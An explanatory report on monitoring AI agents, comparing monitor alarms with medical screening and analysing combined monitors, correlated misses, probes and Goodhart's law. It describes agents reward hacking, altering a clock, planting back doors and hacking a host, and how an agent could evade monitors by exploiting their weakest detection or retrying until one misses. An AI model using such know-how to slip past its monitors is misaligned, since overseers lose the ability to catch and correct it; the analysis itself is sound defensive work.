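### Ignoring the alarm, or believing it too easily

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after hearing many false alarms. It is a well-known problem in hospitals. Drew and colleagues reported in 2014 that bedside monitors in one hospital's intensive care units raised more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. They reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. For this report's example monitor, more than 99% of alarms are false.

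In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An engineer who did the same with the example monitor would open 1 flagged log in 160, although at a cost ratio of 500 she should open all of them if she has time. She wouldn't be careless by ordinary standards, since most people would stop looking after 160 logs in a row with nothing in them.

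People can also trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias or complacency. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

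A monitor that gives a written explanation with its score could influence engineers in the same way. METR's monitor praised the agent that had altered the clock, and a tired reviewer might well have accepted the praise. As a precaution, engineers can record their own judgement before reading the explanation.

### Finding more cases without preventing more harm

Even when engineers read every alarm and judge it correctly, the company could gain little if it would have discovered the problem soon anyway, if the problem would have done no harm, or if nobody can fix it. Cancer screening provides the best evidence on this because its trials have been large enough to compare outcomes for people with and without the test.

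Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that a urine test can detect early. Japan began screening infants nationwide in the 1980s and found many cases, and nearly all of those children did well after treatment. In 2002 Schilling and colleagues reported on a German programme that had tested about 1.5 million one-year-olds and found 149 cancers. Deaths from neuroblastoma were 1.3 per 100,000 children in the areas that offered screening and 1.2 in those that didn't. Many neuroblastomas in infants disappear on their own, and screening mostly found those, while the dangerous ones tended to appear later. Japan stopped its programme soon afterwards.

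UKCTOCS, a British trial of ovarian cancer screening, followed more than 200,000 women for a median of 16 years. One group had yearly blood tests, with ultrasound scans for women with worrying results. Compared with unscreened women, this group had 47% more cancers diagnosed at stage I, the earliest, and 10% fewer at stages III and IV, when cancer has spread. But Menon and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 0.6% of the women in each group had died of the disease. Screening found some cancers earlier, but evidently not early enough, or not the right ones, for treatment to save lives.

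The newest large trial, NHS-Galleri, is especially relevant because its test has almost exactly the same detection rate as the example monitor. Galleri looks in a blood sample for DNA shed by tumours of many kinds. About 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77 gave blood once a year for up to three years. The researchers tested the samples from half of them and stored the rest. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, report the accuracy:

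| | Galleri | Example monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 30.7% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 0.45% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 69 | 6.2 |
| Base rate | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 52% | 0.6% |

The 30.7% combines cancers with very different detection rates. Galleri detected 89% of liver and bile duct cancers but only 2.5% of melanomas. Detection was also better in the first year (37%) than in the third (27%), because the first round picked up cancers that had been growing unnoticed. A company that scans all its old code with a new monitor could see a similarly good first month and overestimate how well the monitor will do later.

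These are excellent alarms by the standards of this subject. Half of them correctly indicated cancer, the test usually predicted correctly where the cancer was, and every positive result led to an urgent referral for investigation. But the trial failed in its main aim, which was to reduce stage III and IV diagnoses of 12 dangerous types of cancer. The researchers had expected a reduction of about 20%. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 3% higher in the tested group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Stage IV diagnoses fell from 394 to 341, but stage III diagnoses rose from 287 to 360.

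That may be less discouraging than it sounds, because some of the additional stage III cancers may be ones that doctors would otherwise have found at stage IV. The fall in stage IV was largest in the third year, and diagnoses after an emergency hospital visit fell by 21%. But these are secondary results, and Galleri's maker, GRAIL, paid for the trial and helped run it.

Opinion on what to do next is divided. *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) quotes an editorial published alongside the results, which says that whether the test is ready for population-wide screening gets "an unambiguous 'no.'" McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* reports that an advisory committee to the US drug regulator was split and that one member changed his vote twice. In October 2026, with approval apparently on its way, The Cancer Letter's *Letai*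 (2026) reported that the director of the US National Cancer Institute thought the data didn't support widespread use.

### Lead time and overdiagnosis

Galleri detected 937 cancers, but the tested group had only 237 more cancers in total than the other group (3,637 against 3,400). So roughly 700 of the 937 would have been found during the trial anyway, through symptoms or ordinary screening. For these people, the test changed when they were diagnosed and perhaps at what stage.

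A long lead time or overdiagnosis could explain the other 237 or so. Lead time is how much earlier a test finds a disease than it would otherwise have come to light. If it is long, the untested group has the same cancers and will learn of them later. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused the person any trouble, and in that case the untested group will never catch up. Sasieni and colleagues think overdiagnosis is unlikely, because people whose cancers such tests detect survive about as long as other cancer patients. But they accept that the trial results can't yet show which explanation is right, and the gap between the groups had not closed when they counted.

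Lead time also makes survival figures misleading. A man whose cancer is diagnosed from symptoms at 67 and who dies at 70 has survived for three years. If a test had found the cancer at 64 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but his recorded survival would be six years. Overdiagnosis inflates the figures further by adding patients who would not have died of the disease. Trials therefore compare deaths in the whole tested group with deaths in the whole untested group.

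No measure of accuracy will reveal overdiagnosis. The laboratory confirms that an overdiagnosed cancer is cancer, so it counts as a correct alarm and raises both the detection rate and the predictive value.

AI monitors can have the same problem. Suppose an agent disables a test to get its code accepted, but the company runs every test again before release. An alarm about this would be correct but prevent nothing. The cost ratio of 500 for a second look assumed that real cases do serious damage if left alone. If four out of five would have done no damage, the ratio falls to 100. Reading an average alarm, with odds of 1 to 161, is then no longer worthwhile, but reading the 200 highest-scoring alarms still is, since their odds average about 1 to 47.

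The comparison with medical screening slightly understates the value of AI monitors. The company can learn something about what the model tends to do even from harmless misbehaviour, and detecting it doesn't lead to unnecessary surgery, as detecting a harmless condition in a patient can.

### A programme with a measured benefit and a measured cost

Screening can work despite a lot of overdiagnosis. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) offered repeated PSA blood tests to about half of its 162,000 men. After 23 years, the men offered screening were 13% less likely to die of prostate cancer (Roobol et al., 2025). Screening prevented one death for every 456 men invited, or one for every 12 additional men diagnosed.

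The second figure is close to a ratio of harm to benefit for the whole programme. Most of the 12 men gained nothing from their diagnosis, and some had treatment that left them incontinent or impotent. People can reasonably disagree about whether preventing one death justifies that harm, but they know how many additional diagnoses it takes. After 9 years the figure had been 48 additional diagnoses per death prevented, so anyone who judged the programme then would have greatly overestimated the harm for each death prevented. NHS-Galleri has followed people for a median of only 17 months since their last test, so a final verdict on it would also be premature. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that nobody has shown a benefit large enough to justify testing everyone.

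### What screening bodies ask for

In 1968 Wilson and Jungner wrote ten principles of screening for the World Health Organization, and health authorities still use versions of them. Only two are mainly about the test. Others require an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, an understanding of how the disease develops untreated, an agreed policy on whom to treat, and a cost in proportion to the benefit. The UK National Screening Committee's current criteria also require evidence from high-quality randomized trials that the programme reduces deaths or illness, and that its benefits outweigh harms such as overdiagnosis.

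Most of this carries over to AI monitoring. Before switching on a monitor, a company should decide what an engineer does after an alarm, what would confirm or dismiss it, and who may stop an agent at night. It needs enough reviewers for the alarms it expects and some idea of what happens when misbehaviour goes uncaught. Wilson and Jungner wanted screening to be a continuing process, and companies have an extra reason to treat monitoring the same way because they keep replacing the model they monitor.

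The medical requirement for an acceptable follow-up test is much easier to meet with AI agents. A biopsy can injure a healthy person, while reading a log mostly takes time, although it may expose a customer's private data. An engineer can pause a session, keep a copy and resume it later. She can also rerun the task, perhaps 20 times, for less than the price of an hour of her work. Clean reruns don't prove the agent is safe, though, because an agent that sabotages the task 1 time in 20 has a 36% chance of behaving well in all 20 runs.

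Curing one patient doesn't help the next, but a company that confirms one case of sabotage can search all its other sessions for the same trick, block it everywhere and perhaps retrain the model. Finding 4 of each day's 100 real cases may then be enough if the other 96 resemble them, but it won't be if each back door is different.

Reading logs takes little effort and is reversible, so it would be unreasonable to demand a randomized trial first. The case for a trial is stronger when the response is disruptive, such as suspending agents automatically. A company could copy the design of NHS-Galleri by scoring every session but hiding the alarms for a random half, at least for work where a missed case would do limited damage. It would then count the incidents discovered in other ways, such as through failures and customer complaints.

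Suppose such incidents follow 1 session in 10,000, and acting on alarms prevents a fifth of them. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 4.7 million sessions in each half, which would take about three months at 100,000 sessions a day. If its engineers read only 200 alarms a day and so prevent at most 4% of incidents, the trial would take at least seven years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. For a disaster that follows 1 session in 10 million, detecting even a one-fifth reduction would take about 260 years. The company would therefore have to test its response to those alarms with planted cases, checking that someone reads the alarm, recognizes the problem and stops the agent in time.

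## Combining several monitors whose mistakes overlap

The example monitor raises no alarm on 69% of misbehaving sessions. Engineers never open the logs of those sessions, so better reviewing can't catch them. A second monitor might catch some. How much it helps depends on whether the two monitors miss the same sessions and on what the company does when only one raises an alarm.

### Acting on any alarm or only on all of them

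The two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of real cases, and their false positive rates are f₁ and f₂. We assume for now that their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other.

If the company acts when either monitor raises an alarm, a real case escapes only when both miss it. The misses multiply and the false alarms roughly add up:

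miss rate = m₁m₂

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) ≈ f₁ + f₂

If the company acts only when both monitors raise an alarm, the false alarms multiply, but detection falls:

detection rate = (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

false positive rate = f₁f₂

For two monitors that each perform like the example monitor, this gives:

| | Detection rate | False positive rate | Odds that an alarm is real, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
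|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 31% | 5% | 1 to 161 |
| Act on either alarm | 52% | 9.8% | 1 to 186 |
| Act only on both | 9.6% | 0.25% | 1 to 26 |

Moving the first monitor's cut-off can achieve much of this change without a second monitor. At a false positive rate of 9.8%, a single example monitor catches 44% of real cases, so adding a second catches only 8 percentage points more. At a false positive rate of 0.25%, a single monitor catches 4.9% of real cases, and adding a second doubles that.

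Adding the two scores and setting one cut-off for the total works better than either rule. The gap between real and harmless cases doubles, while the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √2, so the separation rises from 1.15 to 1.63. The company then catches 63% of real cases at a 9.8% false positive rate, or 12% of them at a 0.25% false positive rate. Unlike a count of alarms, the total distinguishes a session that just misses both cut-offs from one with very low scores on both monitors.

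### A cheap check before an expensive one

A company that can't afford to run its best monitor on every session can run it only on the sessions that a cheaper one flags. This applies the "both" rule in stages. The first monitor should be sensitive, because the second doesn't check sessions the first doesn't flag.

Take a cheap probe that catches 90% of real cases and flags 10% of harmless ones, followed by a language model that reads the flagged sessions, catches 80% of the real cases among them and flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million sessions:

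| | Real cases | Harmless sessions | Odds of a real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 to 999 |
| Flagged by the probe | 900 | 99,900 | 1 to 111 |
| Flagged by the probe and the language model | 720 | 999 | 1 to 1.4 |

Nearly all of the probe's alarms are false, but 0.9% of the sessions it passes to the language model are real cases, compared with 0.1% of all sessions. If the language model read all million sessions, it would catch 800 real cases and raise 9,990 false alarms. Screening with the probe first misses 80 more real cases but cuts both the reading and the false alarms tenfold. The example monitor would be a poor first stage because it catches only 62% of real cases, even at a cut-off that flags 20% of harmless sessions.

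Screening for type 1 diabetes looks for antibodies against the cells that make insulin, which are usually in a child's blood years before symptoms appear. Bonifacio and Ziegler (2025), in *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*, give the example of a test that detects 90% of affected children and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 0.4% of children are affected, testing a million of them yields 3,600 correct alarms and 9,960 false ones, so 27% of alarms are real. Requiring a positive result on a second test with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave 3,240 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 97% would be real.

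That calculation holds only if the two tests make different mistakes. Bonifacio and Ziegler recommend a cheap first test that rules out more than 98% of samples, then a different type of test for the rest, because a false positive on one type probably won't recur on the other. Children who test positive on both give a second blood sample, in case somebody mishandled the first. With this procedure, their programme in Bavaria diagnosed early diabetes in 569 of 203,354 children, or 0.28%. Other researchers have questioned whether the second type of test is necessary, but the precaution seems sensible at such a low base rate.

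The same problem can affect the two-stage monitor. The second stage's 1% false positive rate may come from tests on ordinary harmless sessions, but in use it receives only sessions that the probe flagged as suspicious. If it flags 5% of the harmless ones, it raises about 5,000 false alarms instead of 999, and the odds that an alarm is real fall from 1:1.4 to about 1:7. Developers should measure the second stage's false positive rate on harmless sessions that the probe has flagged.

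### When both monitors miss the same cases

Correlated failure means that two monitors miss the same cases more often than chance would predict. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where each monitor scores 1 for a real case it misses and 0 for one it catches. The standard deviation of such a variable is √(m(1 − m)). By definition, the correlation times the two standard deviations equals the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds m₁m₂. So:

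P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Two monitors that each miss 10% of real cases would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent. If their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.3, they together miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. The second monitor is still useful because it cuts misses by nearly two-thirds, but anyone who multiplied the miss rates would expect a cut of nine-tenths.

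| ρ | Each misses 69% | Each misses 10% | Each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 6.4% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 69% | 10% | 1% |

Assuming that monitors make independent mistakes leads to a larger relative error when the monitors are better. A correlation of 0.3 barely matters for two example monitors, but it multiplies the joint miss rate by about 31 for two monitors that each miss 1%. The assumption is therefore riskiest for a company that relies on two excellent monitors to make a disaster nearly impossible.

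Overlap can help or hurt, depending on when the company acts. If it acts on either alarm, overlapping misses hurt, but overlapping false alarms help because engineers have fewer harmless sessions to investigate. If it acts only when both monitors raise an alarm, overlapping misses help and overlapping false alarms hurt.

Adding up the scores doesn't avoid the problem. If the scores of any two monitors have a correlation of r among real cases and also among harmless ones, n monitors with a separation of d' each give a total with a separation of:

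d' × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

For example, ten monitors with r = 0.5 reach 1.56. Adding more cannot raise this above 1.63, which two independent monitors with the same r would reach.

#### Why separate development isn't enough

Monitors built by different teams won't necessarily make independent mistakes. Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, so for critical systems they proposed having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the versions would still fail together.

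Their argument carries over to monitors. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of case x, the probability that a monitor developed in the usual way misses it. Two teams work separately, so on any one case their monitors miss independently, and the probability that both miss it is θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of this over all cases. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

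P(both miss) = m² + Var(θ)

where m is the average miss rate. The joint rate equals m² only if every case is equally difficult.

Suppose monitors miss 5% of ordinary cases and 55% of hard ones, and a tenth of cases are hard. Each monitor then misses 10% of cases on average. If two monitors are built separately, the cases missed by both are 0.25% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 3.25% overall. More than nine-tenths of these joint misses are hard cases. The monitors' mistakes overlap because the same cases are hard for both, even though they share no code and neither was copied from the other.

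Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and on two of those tests eight versions failed. Some of the failures came from awkward geometry, such as points in a straight line, which different programmers handled wrongly in different ways.

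In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

If the cases that are hard for one monitor are no harder than average for the other, the covariance is zero and the misses are independent on average. If those cases are easier than average for the other monitor, both will miss the same case less often than independent monitors would. So a company should look for a second monitor whose hard cases are different, which may mean one that uses different information. Another language model that reads the same logs is less promising, even if a second team builds it.

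### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

Most monitors of AI agents are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

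These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't values of ρ. The joint miss rate depends on how often both are wrong. Two monitors that both clear a misbehaving session have given the same wrong answer by definition, so measuring their agreement in those cases wouldn't show how often they miss together.

Another of their experiments simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would fail to get an interview with any of the 20 firms (0.75 to the power of 20). With language models, around 20% did. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models may have been right to agree. Still, the last few firms interviewed far fewer of the applicants rejected by the others than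 they would have with independent rankings. Similarly, a fifth or sixth language model added to a company's monitoring could catch far fewer of the problems the others missed than an independent monitor would.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap in mistakes beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, the measure amounts to:

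(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. On a set of misbehaving sessions, for two monitors with equal miss rates, this is exactly ρ. Goel and colleagues used a more detailed version for multiple-choice questions. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, then compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. Harder questions explained little of this, and switching to a different network architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

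Goel and colleagues also found that language models used as judges favour models that resemble them. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) estimated that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges still favoured similar models after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

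A monitor that resembles the agent it watches could accept the agent's mistakes as correct. METR encountered a similar problem when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that helped to analyse more than 1,000 transcripts, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. A second language model reading the same transcripts could also accept the agent's account, even if another company made it.

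The exam studies are good evidence that ρ is above zero for most pairs of language models, but they don't show how large it is for monitors that read agent logs. To estimate it, a company should run both monitors on the same known bad sessions and count how many both miss, rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

#### A weak monitor that fails differently

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail under the same conditions.

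Dung and Mai assessed seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three methods that companies can easily add to current training share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. By contrast, debate (training AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge) and representation engineering (changing the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty) have largely different weaknesses. Both clearly fail under only one of the seven conditions, in which the system behaves well in training but generalizes from it dangerously.

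Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, so its individual judgements don't deserve much weight. More weight is due to their general advice that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

The formula for joint misses supports this. Suppose a company has a monitor that misses 10% of real cases. Adding an equally good monitor whose misses correlate with the first's at ρ = 0.65 reduces the joint misses to 6.9%. Adding the example monitor, which misses 69% of cases on its own, also reduces them to 6.9% if its misses are independent. The company would have to accept the example monitor's 5% false positive rate, but a moderate proxy can still be the right one to add even if it looks useless beside a better one.

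### Layered monitoring at AI companies

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. It has four automated layers and then a human response:

- Layer 0 consists of probes on the model's internal activity.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

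The order suggests running the checks in stages, starting with the one that uses the fewest resources. Stages can make the false positive rate very low. If each of four layers forwarded 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones, with independent mistakes, only 1 harmless session in 10,000 would reach a person. But the system would miss 34% of the real cases, even though each layer missed only 10% of those it checked. If the layers all missed the same cases, the system would miss only 10%.

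Testing each layer separately isn't enough, because the share of bad sessions the system catches depends on how much the layers' mistakes overlap. The company also has to run known bad sessions through the whole system and count how many reach a person who recognizes them. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which people try to get past the monitoring.

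OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one safeguard alongside training models to behave well, running them in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and blocking certain actions. A sandbox restricts an agent whether or not its session looks suspicious. Sandboxes fail because of things like software bugs and wrong settings, so a sandbox is less likely than a second monitor to fail in the same sessions as the first monitor.

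#### Probes as the first layer

Goodfire, a company that studies and sells tools for examining the inside of neural networks, built probes that could serve as a first layer of monitoring that takes little compute. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models have an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task. The researchers found the signal by comparing average internal activity on different sets of simple, artificial code examples. To check what it meant, they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly, which included a passage about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and another about an AI system that cheated by hiding information in images.

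A probe adds very little computation to what the model already does, so it can score a session while the session is running. Goodfire describes monitoring with a second language model as slow and "prohibitively expensive" at large scale, and mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If a probe flagged a tenth of those, the next layer would still have to check 48 million.

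According to Goodfire, the probes catch cheating that reasoning monitors miss, and they generalize well beyond their training examples. Catching what the first monitor misses makes a second one worth having, but a strictly staged system would lose that benefit. If a language model that reads only the text has to confirm the probe's alarms, it will probably clear sessions where the written reasoning looks innocent. To keep the benefit, a company should send sessions with very high probe scores straight to a person, or to a check that can gather new evidence, such as running the agent's code.

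Whether the probe needs a second stage depends on the base rate. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open models and three sets of test tasks. These rates include runs in which the model copied a remembered solution instead of working it out, which partly explains why they are so much higher than the rates of severe misconduct in ordinary coding sessions. At a base rate of 50%, even the example monitor's alarms are right 86% of the time. A developer who wants to remove cheating from training runs could act on such an alarm directly, while a company looking for something that happens in 1 session in 1,000 needs the later stages.

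### Watching the same agent many times

Instead of adding monitors, a company can use one monitor repeatedly. Suppose one of its agents has a fault that makes it misbehave in every session, and the example monitor scores ten of them. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that it raises at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.69¹⁰ = 97.5%

But an agent that never misbehaves also has ten chances to set off the monitor, and the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Repetition has made the "any alarm" rule very sensitive and nearly useless for telling the two apart. The company can do much better by requiring several alarms:

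| Alarms required out of ten | Faulty agents caught | Innocent agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 87% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 64% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 38% | 0.1% |

Requiring three alarms before flagging an agent catches twice as many faulty agents as a single session would, and flags a quarter as many innocent ones. Adding up the ten scores works even better, because it increases the separation by a factor of √10, to 3.65. That is enough to catch 71% of faulty agents while flagging 0.1% of innocent ones. So in principle, a moderate proxy can become a strong one if the company can wait for enough sessions and the harm from the first few is tolerable.

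Sessions by one agent are not independent either, because they have a lot in common. An agent that tests the company's defences may look suspicious every day, and one that plants well-hidden back doors may look innocent every day. In the extreme case, the monitor catches the same 31% of faulty agents every time and never catches the others, so checking ten sessions finds no more of them than checking one. Scoring the same transcript ten times is worse than scoring ten different sessions, because it removes only the random variation in the monitor's own ratings. Giving the agent varied work should help more, since a fault that is hard to see in one task may be obvious in another.

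Repeated monitoring also works poorly on an agent that misbehaves only occasionally. If the agent misbehaves in one session out of ten, the monitor raises an alarm in 7.6% of its sessions on average, barely above the 5% for an innocent agent. After ten sessions, the monitor has raised at least one alarm on 55% of such agents and 40% of innocent ones.

Repeating a test can still find new cases when the condition develops over time. Bonifacio and Ziegler estimate that one test at age three identifies about 35% of the children who will develop type 1 diabetes by 18. Testing at two and six identifies about 65%, and adding a third test at ten brings this to about 80%. The later tests find children who developed antibodies after the earlier ones, whom retesting the first blood sample would miss. An agent can similarly change when its developers update the model or give it new tools.

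## When the monitored agent can react to the monitor

An agent's behaviour can change because a company monitors it, and the change can make the monitor less accurate even though nobody has altered the monitor. A blood test for cancer doesn't have this problem, because a tumour doesn't grow differently when a hospital starts using the test. The example monitor's 31% detection rate comes from past sessions in which a low score gave the agent no advantage. Once a low score does give an advantage, the misbehaviour that remains will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

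This can happen in three ways. The company's own procedures may keep the cases that the monitor misjudges. Training may reward the agent for looking safe. Or the agent may work out which misbehaviour is hardest for the monitor to detect and choose it. The agent needs to know something about the monitor only in the last case.

### Goodhart's law

Suppose the company discards any work that the example monitor flags and tells the agent to start again. An agent that adds a back door on every attempt has a 69% chance of getting one past the monitor on the first attempt. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance is 90% within two attempts and 97% within three. The chance rises even though the agent isn't trying to fool anybody, because the procedure continues until the monitor makes a mistake.

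Retrying can still be sensible. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the agent can easily try again. Retrying works for an agent that rarely misbehaves because its next attempt will probably be harmless.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts, he observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four versions, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes:

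- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is only partly correlated with the goal, so anyone who picks the best scores also picks errors that happen to be favourable. The repeated attempts are an example, and so is choosing basketball players by height alone.
- In extremal Goodhart, the search for better scores leads outside the range in which the correlation holds. Developers may know that sessions with low scores are usually harmless, but have hardly any sessions with extremely low scores to check.
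- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal, so changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, for instance, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better.
- In adversarial Goodhart, somebody deliberately games the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional version of Goodhart's law as the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to discount a good score. The extremal version is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

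How much harm optimization pressure does depends on the proxy's largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that which law applies depends on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. If large gaps are rare enough, an extreme score still mostly reflects the goal, but if they are more common, it is more likely to be a huge error. Two proxies with the same correlation of 0.5 can therefore behave differently under pressure, and the correlation won't show which is safer.

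*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained language models against an imperfect measure of answer quality. The paper says its results probably don't cover models that deliberately manipulate the measure, because the models it tested were too weak to do so. It warns that the results might stop holding once models become capable enough.

### The lowest detection rate

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of nine kinds of violation and 20% of a tenth. If all ten are equally common, it catches 83% of violations overall. But an agent that knows about the weakness, and can achieve its goal through the tenth kind, faces a detection rate of only 20%.

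The gap can be even wider. In the earlier example, the monitor catches all crude misbehaviour but can't distinguish the well-hidden 70% from harmless behaviour, and its overall detection rate was 33.5%. Against an agent that always hides its misbehaviour well, the detection rate is 5%, the same as the false positive rate, so an alarm gives no evidence about whether the agent misbehaved.

Researchers who study arms-control inspections have long had to plan for opponents who choose how to cheat. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe a rule from Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir. First fix the false positive rate, α. Then, for each possible inspection procedure δ, find the way of cheating ω that it misses most often. Finally, choose the procedure for which this worst miss rate is smallest:

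β(α) = min over δ of [max over ω of β(δ, ω)]

where β(δ, ω) is the probability that procedure δ misses violation ω.

The monitor that averages 83% catches more violations on average than one that catches 60% of every kind at the same false positive rate. The second is better under the rule, however, because its worst rate is 60% instead of 20%. A company that is unsure what its agent knows can choose between them by estimating w, the probability that the agent knows the first monitor's weakness and uses it. The first monitor's expected detection rate is 83% minus 63 percentage points times w, so it is the better choice if w is below about 37%.

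The rule is too pessimistic when the monitor's weak spot covers only minor harms. A company can accept 20% detection of exaggerated progress reports if the monitor catches 90% of back doors. The rule can also be too optimistic, because developers can measure detection only for violations they have thought of. Korbak and colleagues suggest that evaluations may need a red team that tries to get past the safeguards, since most of the risk might come from someone trying to do so.

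The National Research Council had a similar worry about using polygraphs to catch spies. Its accuracy estimates came from people with no training in countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to beat the test. The council found that people can consciously alter every bodily signal the polygraph measures, and that some countermeasures apparently work in the laboratory. It didn't know whether a trained examiner would notice them. Major security threats are the most likely to use countermeasures well, because they have strong incentives and enough resources, so the test may be least accurate for the people it is meant to find.

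### The inspection game

The base rate can also react to monitoring. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) notes that someone without an umbrella can use the probability of rain to decide whether to go out, because rain doesn't depend on what people decide. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who also respond to how much people speed. Tsebelis calls it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy to treat the second decision like the first, as if the driver faced only nature and not other people.

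The simplest model of the second problem is an inspection game. An agent chooses whether to violate a rule, and a company chooses whether to inspect, without seeing each other's choice. Let g be the agent's gain from a violation that goes undetected and L its loss if the company catches it. An inspection costs the company k and catches a violation with probability s. An uncaught violation does harm V, and catching it prevents all of that harm. The average payoffs are:

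| | Company inspects | Company doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | Agent: (1 − s)g − sL. Company: −k − (1 − s)V | Agent: g. Company: −V |
| Agent complies | Agent: 0. Company: −k | Agent: 0. Company: 0 |

If the company always inspects, the agent does better by complying when:

sL > (1 − s)g

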